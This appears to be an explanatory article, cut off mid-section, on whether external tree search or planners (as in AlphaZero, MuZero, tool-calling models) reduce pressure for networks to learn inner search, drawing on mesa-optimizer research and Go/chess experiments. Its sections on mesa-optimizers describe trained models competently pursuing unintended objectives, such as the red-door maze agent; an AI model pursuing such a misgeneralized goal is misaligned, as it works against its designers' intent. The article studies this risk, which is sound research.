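# Keeping search in outside planners and tools instead of in a neural network's weights

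## What does it mean to keep search outside a network's weights?

Many AI systems pair a neural network with a search procedure that people wrote. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic training process rather than by hand. A search procedure generates several options, scores them against an objective and picks one that scores well. The best-known pairing is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its network evaluates positions, and ordinary code uses those evaluations to explore what might happen next. A chatbot that uses a route planner or a chess engine also pairs a network with search code that people wrote, but in that case the network calls the search.

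In 2019 a group of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, suggested that pairings of this kind might be safer. Training can in principle produce a network that searches within its own weights for outcomes that satisfy an objective nobody chose. If written code already does the searching, a second search inside the network may be less useful.

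In *outside search*, human-written code does the searching, whether the code calls a learned network or the network calls the code. In *inside search*, the network's own learned computation does the searching within a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output).

### The parts of a search in one chess position

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows the state of AlphaZero's search at one moment in a game against Stockfish, a champion chess program. Stockfish, playing Black, has just moved its queen to f8 on move 29. AlphaZero's options include pushing one pawn to c6 or another to d5.

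To compare these moves, a program needs a *world model*, a way to determine which state follows from an action. In chess, the world model is the rules, which people can write down completely. AlphaZero's code uses them to compute the position after each move, detect when a game has ended and score the finished game.

The *objective* is the game's final score: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. People chose it, and it is exact, but it applies only to finished games. At move 30, most lines a program can examine stop long before checkmate.

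An *evaluator* fills the gap by scoring unfinished positions. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played had an evaluator built from features that chess experts designed, such as king safety and pawn structure. AlphaZero's evaluator is a number between −1 and +1 that its network outputs to estimate how the game will end. The difference between this evaluator and the objective matters because people wrote the objective but training produced the evaluator, and in the middle of a game the search relies almost entirely on the evaluator.

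Another output of AlphaZero's network serves as a *policy network*, which gives each legal move a probability so that the search can focus on the likelier moves. This selectivity helped AlphaZero beat Stockfish in the 2018 chess matches while examining about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

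AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which visits promising moves more often and averages the scores found below them. The root of the tree is the current position, and the branches are moves. Each simulation moves down the tree from the root, adds one new position at the bottom and updates the records along the way. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

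**Selection.** For every move *a* in a position *s* the code stores a visit count *N*, an average score *Q* and the policy network's probability *P*. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*, where

$$U = \frac{c_{\text{puct}} \times P \times \sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{N + 1}$$

and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of visits to all the moves from *s* taken together.

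This is the PUCT rule in the form used by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). *Q* is higher for moves that have scored well so far. *U* is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the policy network favours, shrinks each time the search visits the move, and grows slowly while the search visits other moves. The constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> scales the bonus.

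AlphaZero lets that constant rise with the number of visits, by a formula that *Chess AI* (2021) reproduces:

$$C(s) = \log\frac{1+N(s)+c_{\text{base}}}{c_{\text{base}}} + c_{\text{init}}$$

Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero at DeepMind, posted the settings in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018): 19,652 for *c*<sub>base</sub> and 1.25 for *c*<sub>init</sub>. With these values, the constant rises from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations, which hardly matters, and to about 5.2 over a million.

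**Expansion and evaluation.** The walk eventually reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The code adds the position and runs the network on it once to get its value and a probability for each legal move. If the game has ended, the code uses the true result instead of the network's value.

The code then carries the value back along the path to the root. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its *Q* becomes the mean of all the values found below it. The value changes sign at each step (*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, 2020) because a position that is good for White is equally bad for Black. Traditional chess programs instead assume best play by both sides and carry back only the value of the best line.

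After its simulations finish, AlphaZero in match play makes the move with the most visits at the root of the search tree. In training, it picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, which makes the games more varied. Visit counts are a more stable guide than average evaluations because a single mistaken evaluation can give a high average to a move the search has tried only once.

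A few simulations by hand make this concrete. Take the position above and suppose that the policy network gives c6 a probability of 0.6 and d5 a probability of 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over all other moves. Set the constant to 1 and let unvisited moves start with an average of 0. (These numbers are invented for the example; all values are from White's side.)

| Simulation | *Q* + *U* for c6 | *Q* + *U* for d5 | Move followed | Value of the new position | Record afterwards |
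|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | c6 (the higher probability breaks the tie) | +0.2 | c6: 1 visit, average +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.50 | 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.30 | c6, then Black's likeliest reply | −0.4 | c6: 2 visits, average −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 + 0.6 × 1.41/3 = 0.18 | 0 + 0.3 × 1.41/1 = 0.42 | d5 | +0.3 | d5: 1 visit, average +0.3 |

The move c6 looked good until the search evaluated Black's reply. If the search stopped here, it would still play c6, because c6 has two visits and d5 has one. If it continues and the positions below d5 keep scoring about +0.3, d5 takes the lead with the fifth simulation. In the real game, AlphaZero similarly considered c6 and eventually played d5.

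The starting value the code gives to unvisited moves changes this example a lot. AlphaGo Zero used 0, as in the table. AlphaZero used −1, the value of a lost game, according to the release notes of Lc0 (2018), an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. With −1 in the table, and if the average for c6 stayed at −0.1, the search would not try d5 until the fourteenth simulation. Details like this in the written code determine how much the search relies on the policy network's first guess.

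The search also adds a great deal of playing strength. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating in Go of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network alone played its most probable move. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of about 64%.

### Mesa-optimizers

The 2019 suggestion was motivated by the worry that the network itself could also learn to do something like this search, without anyone programming it to. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, AlphaZero's tree search is an optimizer, and so is the training process, which searches through possible weights. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained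 model that is itself an optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and its objective is called the mesa-objective.

By this definition, whether a system searches depends on what happens inside it, not on how well it performs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably without searching for anything. Likewise, a network might play excellent chess using only a huge collection of learned rules of thumb. *Look-ahead* is a middle case in which a network represents future moves and uses them to choose its current one. It is weaker than search because the network need not compare alternatives.

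Why would a mesa-optimizer's objective differ from the one in training? Hubinger and colleagues write the situation as two nested choices:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where } \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Training picks the weights θ whose behaviour π scores best on the training objective *O*<sub>base</sub>. The model produces that behaviour by maximizing its inner objective, *O*<sub>mesa</sub>. Training doesn't compare the two objectives directly, so it will keep any inner objective that leads to good behaviour on the training data.

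In their toy example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a new maze with blue doors and some other red objects, the agent may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door. This is worrying because the agent is still competent but pursues the wrong objective, whereas an incompetent agent would only wander about.

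Besides a shortage of data, Hubinger and colleagues cite computation as a cause, arguing that a stand-in for the true objective can be easier to compute. Humans, for example, pursue food and company rather than working out how each act affects their reproduction. Similarly, a chess network that searched internally for moves that win material would not have to predict the whole game, and in most training games it would look much like a network searching for moves that win the game. The paper supports this only with argument and gives no example of a trained model that does it. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that mesa-optimizers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day.

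### The 2019 proposal: hard-coded optimization

Hubinger and colleagues list several ways to make mesa-optimizers less likely, including one they call *hard-coded optimization*. The network supplies only the objective, and hand-written code does the optimizing. Their example of such code is Monte Carlo tree search. The stronger this explicit search is, the less searching the network needs to do for the system to perform well.

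"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that hard-coded search "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers". This is a claim about what training rewards, and it doesn't rule out that a network inside such a system could contain a search. The paper covers the idea in one short paragraph, with no experiment and no estimate of the size of the effect.

The paper later adds that if the optimizer is written as code with a slot for an objective, people can specify that objective or train a model directly to predict it. Training will correct such a model's bad predictions even when they happened to lead to good behaviour, which removes one way a wrong objective can survive. The red-door problem remains because, as the paper acknowledges, a learned model of the objective is still underdetermined outside the training data, so the approach "by itself does not guarantee robust alignment".

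AlphaZero, the obvious example, fits this description only in part, because its network proposes moves as well as supplying an objective. In the worked example, those proposals determined what the search examined first. Some of the choosing therefore happens inside the network, and the design doesn't specify how the network arrives at its proposals.

### Three ways to divide the work

**A tree search around a network** is the pattern AlphaZero uses, in which written code runs the whole process and calls the network whenever it needs an evaluation. The world model can be learned instead of written. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, runs much the same search, but it turns the current position into a list of numbers and uses another network to predict how that list changes after each imagined move (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

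**A symbolic planner fed by a network** divides the work differently. Suppose someone asks a warehouse robot to clear the loading bay before noon. A network translates the request into a formal problem in a planning language, with a starting state, a set of permitted actions and a condition for success. The planner, which is ordinary code, then searches for a sequence of actions that meets the condition. It can check success exactly without a learned evaluator, but if the network mistranslates the request, the planner will solve the wrong problem.

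**A model that calls tools** reverses the AlphaZero pattern. A learned model, usually a language model, acts as the *controller*, selecting which planner or tool to call and what goal to give it. The tool may contain a powerful search, as a chess engine or route finder does, but the network determines whether that search runs and what happens to its answer.

| | World model | Evaluator | Move proposals | Choice of goal |
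|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, coded rules (AlphaZero) | Coded | Learned; coded for finished games | Learned probabilities over the legal moves | Coded (the result of the game) |
| Tree search, learned model (MuZero) | Learned | Learned | Learned | Set by people, as a reward in training |
| Symbolic planner fed by a network | Coded, or written out by the network | Coded (success condition and action costs) | Usually coded | Learned, where the network translates the request |
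| Model that calls tools | Coded inside some tools; otherwise learned | Coded inside some tools; the controller judges the result | Learned (which tool, with which inputs) | Learned, from the user's request |

The search procedure is written code in the first three rows, and also in the fourth when the controller calls a tool that searches. Each row has different learned parts. In AlphaZero, people fixed the goal and the network learned to evaluate positions. With a symbolic planner, the check for whether a plan reaches the goal is exact, but the goal itself may be wrong. A tool-calling model relies on learning the most, including for the decision to search.

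The case for building systems in any of these ways rests on two claims. The first is that the search stays outside, meaning that a network learns less search of its own when it has a written search around it or one it can call. Testing this requires evidence from inside the networks, preferably with a comparison to similar networks that had no outside search. Good play isn't enough evidence, because something can do its job well without searching, as a bottle cap does. AlphaZero is a difficult case for this claim because its training rewards the network for predicting which moves the search will favour.

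The other claim is that a system built this way is easier to inspect. A tree search records every move it considered, how often it visited each one and the average value of each, whereas a search inside the weights leaves no record that is as easy to read. But those averages are calculated from the network's outputs. A reader can see that the move d5 scored +0.3, but still has to find out what the network was responding to when it produced the values behind that score.

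## Why would outside search reduce the pressure to learn search inside?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggests hard-coding optimization and also presents a toy model of when training produces a network that searches. The model leaves out outside search, but it is easy to add. Adding it has no effect on how much searching the network learns to do unless we also assume something about the value of extra performance, so the model alone doesn't support the suggestion.

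### The toy model

In their model, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of options, so picking the best of 1,024 moves takes 10 bits. They assume that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these in advance by tuning the network's rules of thumb, or the trained network can supply them by searching as it runs. Tuning has to cover every situation the network may face, whereas a search deals only with the current one.

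Suppose that an environment contains *N* situations and that each requires a completely different policy. Training then settles on the amount of inside search

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

- *P* is the optimization power of the whole training process, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the power that the network applies in each situation through its own search.
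- *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that goes into producing a network capable of searching with power *x*.

The rest of the training power, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into tuning and is divided among all *N* situations. The *x* is not divided by *N* because the network searches afresh in each situation. Since *P* is the total training power, *f*(*x*) can be at most *P*.

To illustrate how the balance shifts with made-up numbers, let *P* be 10,000 bits and *f*(*x*) be 10*x*², so that each additional bit of inside search takes more training than the one before.

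| Situations (*N*) | Best *x* | Total bits per situation | Total with no inside search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 31.6 (all of *P* goes into search) | 31.6 | 5 |

When a task involves few situations, training can do nearly everything by tuning the network for each one. As the number of situations grows, training can do less tuning for each, so a general ability to search becomes more useful. Tic-tac-toe needs little tuning because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Chess and Go have far more positions, and Hubinger and colleagues think that a network trained to play chess well without an external tree search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search itself.

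The same text appeared on the Alignment Forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), and commenters there questioned two of the model's assumptions. One is that *f*(*x*) is the same in every environment. A commenter called this "blatantly false" because a useful search has to contain knowledge of its domain. For example, finding the longest path through a set of one-way streets is easy if the streets never loop back, but very hard in general. One of the paper's authors agreed that *f*(*x*) is only approximately independent of the environment, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need.

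Another commenter doubted that different tasks need completely different policies. GPT-2, an early language model, did many tasks with the single policy of predicting text. If situations share that much, the effective *N* and the pressure to learn search inside the network are both far smaller than the number of situations suggests.

### Adding outside search

Now let written code supply *e* bits of search in every situation. The total becomes

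$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x + e$$

and since *e* is the same for every *x*, the best *x* stays where it was. With 200 situations it is 10 when there is no outside search and still 10 when outside search supplies 50 bits. Only the total changes, from 55 to 105. Inside search adds 5 bits to the total either way, and the model values those 5 bits just as highly in a system that is already strong.

The 2019 suggestion can be defended by assuming that some level of performance is good enough. Suppose the system needs 54 bits and tuning alone provides 50. Without outside search, the network needs 5.5 bits from its own search, rather than 4, because learning to search uses up some of the tuning. If outside search supplies at least 4 bits, the network needs none. This reading is close to the paper's wording, which concerns how strong the network's own optimization "needs to be".

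But a network that doesn't need to search may do it anyway, since nothing in this version pushes *x* down once performance is good enough. The assumption also fits AlphaZero badly, because AlphaZero trains against itself. Its opponent improves whenever it does, so getting better keeps helping until it plays perfectly.

The alternative is to give inside search a cost of its own and to let extra performance matter less and less. Write *T*(*x*) for the toy model's total without outside search. Training then maximizes

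$$U\big(T(x) + e\big) - k\,c(x)$$

Here *U* converts bits into performance and is concave, which means that it keeps rising but flattens out. The function *c*(*x*) is what inside search uses up, and *k* sets how heavily that counts. At the best *x*, unless it is zero, the gain from slightly more inside search equals its cost:

$$U'\big(T(x) + e\big)\,T'(x) = k\,c'(x)$$

More outside search moves the system to a flatter part of *U*, which reduces the left side without changing the right side. The best *x* must then fall, as long as each additional bit of inside search doesn't require fewer resources than the last.

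Both ingredients are necessary, as the example with 200 situations shows:

| Assumption | Best *x* at *e* = 0 | at *e* = 20 | at *e* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model unchanged | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 54 bits are good enough (smallest *x* that gets there) | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost only: *U*(*y*) = *y*, cost *x*/2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Diminishing returns only: *U*(*y*) = 100 ln *y*, no cost | 10 | 10 | 10 |
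| Both: *U*(*y*) = 100 ln *y*, cost *x* | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0 |

An outside planner reduces the pressure to learn search inside the network only if internal search has both a drawback and diminishing returns. A drawback alone makes the network search less, but by the same amount with or without a planner. If there are diminishing returns but no drawback, the planner changes nothing, because the network still benefits from even a tiny gain.

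Diminishing returns are plausible in chess, because a network that searches harder can't improve on the tree search where it already finds the best move. The drawback of searching inside the network is less obvious. It takes up capacity, since layers that work through possible replies are not available for, say, judging pawn structure. It doesn't slow the network down, because a forward pass through a network of fixed size takes the same time whatever the network computes.

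But search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze, where listing every turn takes a lot of space but a program that finds a path through any maze is short. Training that favours compact networks might therefore produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze. They expect pressure for short descriptions to encourage mesa-optimizers and pressure for short running times to discourage them, so the sign of *k* depends on which pressure is stronger.

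Outside search could reduce inside search more than the smooth curve *f*(*x*) suggests. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to improve performance at least roughly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. If a tree search around the network makes the first parts of that algorithm even less useful, training may never build the rest, and the network would end up with no inside search, whereas the formula predicts only a little less of it.

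### When outside search makes inside look-ahead more valuable

So far *e* has been a fixed number. In AlphaZero it can't be, because the tree search uses the network's evaluations, and better evaluations make the same number of simulations more useful. Suppose each bit of inside search adds half a bit to the outside search's contribution. The best *x* in the example then rises from 10 to 15, so building a planner around the network increases the pressure to search inside it.

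Suppose, for example, that a chess program follows up only three moves in each position (an effective branching factor of 3), since good programs discard most moves early. Searching eight plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one side, produces 3⁸ = 6,561 positions to evaluate at the ends of the lines. If the network's own score for a position already reflects the next two plies as accurately as the search would, the search can stop at six plies and evaluate 3⁶ = 729 positions, a ninth as many.

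Look-ahead inside the network saves time only if it makes each evaluation less than nine times slower. If the original evaluation takes a millisecond, the eight-ply search takes 6.6 seconds. The six-ply search with look-ahead gives an equally good answer, and it takes 2.9 seconds if evaluations are four times slower, or 8.7 seconds if they are twelve times slower.

A network that copied the tree search by scoring all nine positions one after another would be nine times slower and gain nothing. To gain anything, it needs a method that takes less computation than the code's search, such as recognizing that a queen is about to be lost without going through the other replies. This favours rough, partial look-ahead over a faithful copy of the tree search.

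Whether a slower evaluation helps also depends on how the search budget is set. AlphaZero's training allowed 800 simulations per move, however long they took. Under that budget, even the evaluation that is twelve times slower is an improvement, because the system gets two more plies of lookahead from the same 800 simulations. If the budget were set in seconds, the evaluation would have to be less than nine times slower to be an improvement.

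Limits on thinking time don't directly affect the weights, however. Gradient descent can't add or remove layers, so a network of a given size runs at the same speed whether or not it has learned to look ahead. Time limits can still matter indirectly, when people choose the network's size. Comparing networks at equal numbers of simulations gives a bigger, slower network an advantage that it might lose at equal thinking time, and a bigger network has more room for inside search.

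### Would the network have learned to search anyway?

If networks rarely learn to search, outside search prevents little. People who work on mesa-optimizers have disagreed since 2019 about how often networks learn to search, mostly by argument, and several of their arguments are relevant to systems like AlphaZero.

The extended model supports the idea that a network inside a planner is under no pressure to learn search if inside and outside search do the same job and the returns to searching diminish. It doesn't support this idea if look-ahead inside the network improves the evaluations. The pressure also depends on what the network is trained to predict. If it has to predict the outcome of a search, doing some search itself would clearly be useful.

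A commenter under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argued more generally that "just heuristics" (rules of thumb with no search) are enough for any level of performance. A large enough network with enough training could play chess well using a huge collection of them. Adding hand-written search would still improve its play, and the commenter expected the best player at any given amount of computing power to combine the two. The commenter also thought AlphaZero gives too favourable a picture of search. Search generalizes well only if it has the right options and correctly predicts and scores their consequences, and AlphaZero gets the options and predictions from the rules of the game. For the video games Dota and StarCraft, where the system had no perfect simulator, developers didn't take the AlphaZero approach, and training did most of the optimizing.

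One of the paper's authors replied that it is a matter of degree. Heuristics can do well in a varied environment, some search does better, and more search does better still. The author believed that AlphaZero without its tree search played chess at about International Master level (the title below grandmaster), and suspected that its policy network already did some search and would have to do more to match the full system. Neither person had evidence from inside the network.

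Another commenter answered the claim about heuristics with a game that seems to require search. Two players start with an empty string and take turns adding an A or a B. After each turn, the SHA-256 function replaces the string with a hash, a string of 256 bits that looks random and changes completely if one letter of the input changes. The first player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. No position looks more promising than another until the end, so rules of thumb don't help much, but a program can try all 1,024 possible sequences of moves.

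A network could still memorize this version, since a player has to move in only 1,023 positions. The commenter's other version, which has one player and starts from a random string, prevents this. The defender of heuristics conceded the point and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted to not having a definition of them yet.

The hash game is also the clearest case in which outside search should replace inside search. The network can't provide useful information about an unfinished game to the tree search unless it computes SHA-256 itself, which ordinary code does with far less compute. Chess is different because an unfinished position contains a lot of information about how the game will end, and looking a move or two ahead is one way to extract it.

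*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), a later forum post, objects that the argument from compactness measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program and ignores how long that program runs. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is valuable. Gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer within a fixed amount of computation. The post's example is 50 steps in a row, with 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation or memory used to compare candidates can't be used to produce a better first answer.

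According to the post, search may still work best where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. Future training methods might also force networks into a more compact form, as evolution did by passing everything through the genome. The post's argument covers only search, so training could still produce a network that steers towards a goal without comparing options, much as a thermostat does.

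John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom the post criticizes, replied that search has a recursive structure and that some heuristics are useful for almost any problem. He uses "search" broadly, to mean any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution. Trying every option is the crudest such method, and good ones spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Some of what he describes is not search in the narrower sense of comparing options, so the two positions overlap more than the post's title suggests. Another commenter defended the link with compactness, arguing that training is more likely to find simple behaviours because they correspond to a larger share of all possible weight settings. The post's author answered that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions.

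If the post is right, *k* is large enough for the 2019 suggestion to work. But a large *k* also means that the network would have learned little inside search even without an outside planner, so adding one would only reduce an already small amount.

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, expect networks to learn something between a clean search and no search at all. A network with *n* layers could do at most about *n* steps of a tree search in one forward pass, and it would have to store a copy of the procedure in each layer, because a feed-forward network can't run the same layer twice. They think heuristics are a better use of the space, and compare this to a grandmaster who has one second to move and relies on instincts shaped by years of slower calculation. They also think networks may call optimizers that have already been written, but are unlikely to rebuild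 them in their weights.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* also makes testable predictions, such as that a network trained on small packing puzzles will not rediscover the standard step-by-step algorithm for them. A commenter expected that the network would rediscover it if it had enough layers for the puzzle, and thought that a repeated search procedure could be worth the space it takes up if it helped with many tasks.

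That last possibility matters for networks that do more than one job. In a 2021 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Hubinger agreed that comparing many options before every action would be inefficient, and guessed that most systems of the time had no internal search. But he thought people clearly search when they choose strategies, even if they act on habit in between. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked about someone who plans to play Go and then plans moves during the game, Hubinger guessed that the person uses the same machinery for both.

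If a language model had general machinery of that kind, giving it a chess engine would remove only one use for the machinery. In the terms of the model, *e* would be large for chess moves and zero for every other decision the network makes, including when to call the engine. AlphaZero's network has no job besides playing the game, so outside search is most likely to replace inside search there.

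## Does AlphaZero's training push the results of search back into the network?

The toy model in the previous section assumed that training improves the performance of the network and outside search together. AlphaZero's training instead scores the network's output from a single forward pass, using the search's results as the correct answers. A strong search therefore can't make up for a weak network during training, but gives it more to learn.

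### The loss

For each position in AlphaZero's training games, the code stores the share of the search's visits that each move received, **π**, and the final score of the game, *z*, from the viewpoint of the player to move. Later the network receives the position without the search tree and outputs its move probabilities **p** and its value *v*. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a single number, the loss, which Silver and colleagues define as

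$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

- (*z* − *v*)² is the value term. If the network outputs +0.2 and the player goes on to win, this term is 0.64. If the player loses, it is 1.44.
- −**π**ᵀ log **p** is the policy term, known as the cross-entropy. It multiplies each move's share of the visits by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the results and reverses the sign. It is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares exactly.
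- *c*‖θ‖² adds up the squares of all the weights. It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit accidents of particular games.

None of these terms measures how well the network and the search play the game together. Training uses stored visit shares, so it gives the network no credit for a bad proposal that the search corrected.

The value term also trains the network on results of search, because both sides searched before every move of the game that produced *z*. Suppose a position is winning only because of a six-move combination that the search would find. Then *z* will usually be +1, and the network can reduce its training loss by giving the position a high value without searching.

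### One update by hand

In the invented example from the first section, the policy network gave c6 a probability of 0.60, d5 0.30 and all other moves 0.10 together. The search then makes 100 visits, with 15 to c6, 80 to d5 and 5 to the other moves, which we treat as one move to keep the arithmetic short.

The network first produces a raw score for each move, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits *y* into probabilities:

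$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Putting this into the policy term, and using the fact that the visit shares add up to 1, gives

$$-\sum_i \pi_i y_i + \log \sum_j e^{y_j}, \quad \text{whose slope in } y_i \text{ is } p_i - \pi_i$$

The gradient on each logit is therefore the network's probability minus the search's share of visits.

| Move | Network's probability | Share of visits | Gradient on the logit | Probability after one step |
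|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6 | 0.60 | 0.15 | +0.45 | 0.39 |
| d5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.51 |
| Others | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logit for c6 and raises the one for d5. The last column shows the result of subtracting the whole gradient from the logits once. That step cuts the policy term from 1.15 to 0.80. Its minimum is 0.61, reached when the two sets of numbers match. Real training takes far smaller steps and changes the weights, which also affects the network's output in every other position.

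The next time AlphaZero reaches a similar position, d5 starts with a larger exploration bonus, so the search tries it sooner and can use the simulations it saves to examine the replies. The new visit counts may again differ from the network's probabilities. Silver and colleagues describe the search in AlphaGo Zero, which uses the same loss, as a "policy improvement operator" because it usually selects much stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities do. As long as that remains true, the policy term keeps moving the network's probabilities towards the search's visit counts.

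### Patterns or look-ahead

The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so the network gets the same score for giving d5 a probability of 0.80 however it arrives at that number. It may have learned that pushing the d-pawn in similar pawn structures tends to attract search visits, or it may calculate that Black has a good reply to c6.

General patterns may predict the search's visit counts closely in quiet positions, but they are probably less accurate in tactical ones, where moving a single pawn can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder and change the visit counts. A network that ignores the exact sequence of moves will get many of these tactical positions wrong, and it could reduce its loss by representing the next few moves. AlphaZero's training therefore rewards look-ahead wherever patterns predict poorly, if the network has enough capacity for it.

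The network has to learn a shortcut to the search's conclusion because it can't copy the search itself. A search of 800 simulations may run the network about 800 times, while a forward pass runs it once. Training also uses only the final visit counts from the search, not the steps that led to them, whereas researchers have trained some language models on written records of a search.

### Expert iteration

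AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are examples of a method called *expert iteration*. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed it independently of DeepMind. A slow tree search is the expert and a neural network is the apprentice. The method repeats a cycle:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records its preferred moves.
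3. Training fits a new apprentice to those records.
4. The code builds the new apprentice into the search, which gives a stronger expert.

Anthony and colleagues intended the search to discover plans and the network to generalise them to other positions. In ordinary trial-and-error training, a network has to do both. This gives some support to the 2019 suggestion, since a network in expert iteration can learn from a good plan without first finding it by itself. But the cycle works only if the network learns what the search discovers.

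The experiments used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. The first expert was a search with no neural network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and scored positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. After the apprentice had trained on 100,000 of the expert's moves, its choice of best move still differed from the search's in nearly half of all positions. Training on three more batches of the same size made the apprentice 120 Elo stronger, and it then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from.

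That is too few games to show that the apprentice was better, but the two played about equally well, even though the apprentice ran no simulations. This is likely because random playouts are noisy, and a network trained on thousands of searches can average out errors that differ from one search to the next.

Anthony and colleagues also compared an apprentice trained to predict the move the search chose with one trained to predict the full distribution of search visits across moves, as in AlphaZero. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on visits was about 50 Elo stronger. Visit counts contain more of the search's results than the chosen move alone. They show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training penalises the network less for confusing them.

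Adding the apprentice network to the search then produced a player that won 97% of its games against the original search, even though each simulation took twice as long. Doubling the original search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%. As the cycle continued, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts, which had searched with older versions of the network.

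### How much strength ends up in the network?

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating in Go is 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, but the lower rating is still high. In the same tournament, Silver and colleagues gave 3,144 to AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using a tree search on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network without search scored only 89 points less, though its only input was the current position and the moves that led to it.

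The remaining gap of 2,130 points is large, so the network had absorbed only part of what the search could do. Some of the search's results may be especially hard to absorb. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Code can easily follow a long line of forced moves, whereas a network must do it in a fixed number of layers.

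Elo ratings compare players with each other, but some Go endgames have known solutions. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used an exact solver to check the moves of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo extends AlphaZero's method. They tested a weak and a strong network, each without search and with a search of 100 visits, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Endgame set | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 visits |
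|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 variations on one problem | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The strong network without search did better than the weak network with search on every set. On the original and modified problems, which usually have only one or two correct moves, the weak network reached only about 60% even with 102,400 visits, about the same as the strong network scored without search.

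The strong network is also much larger, and in Husna and Müller's timings it took about 53 times as long as the weak one on the same searches. Even so, one evaluation by the strong network takes roughly 1/1,900 of the time of the weak network's longest search. A hundred visits still added about 15 percentage points to the strong network's score on the hard problems, so training hadn't made search redundant.

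In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can reproduce the results of a chess search when that is its only task. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with 50 milliseconds for each estimate. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million weights.

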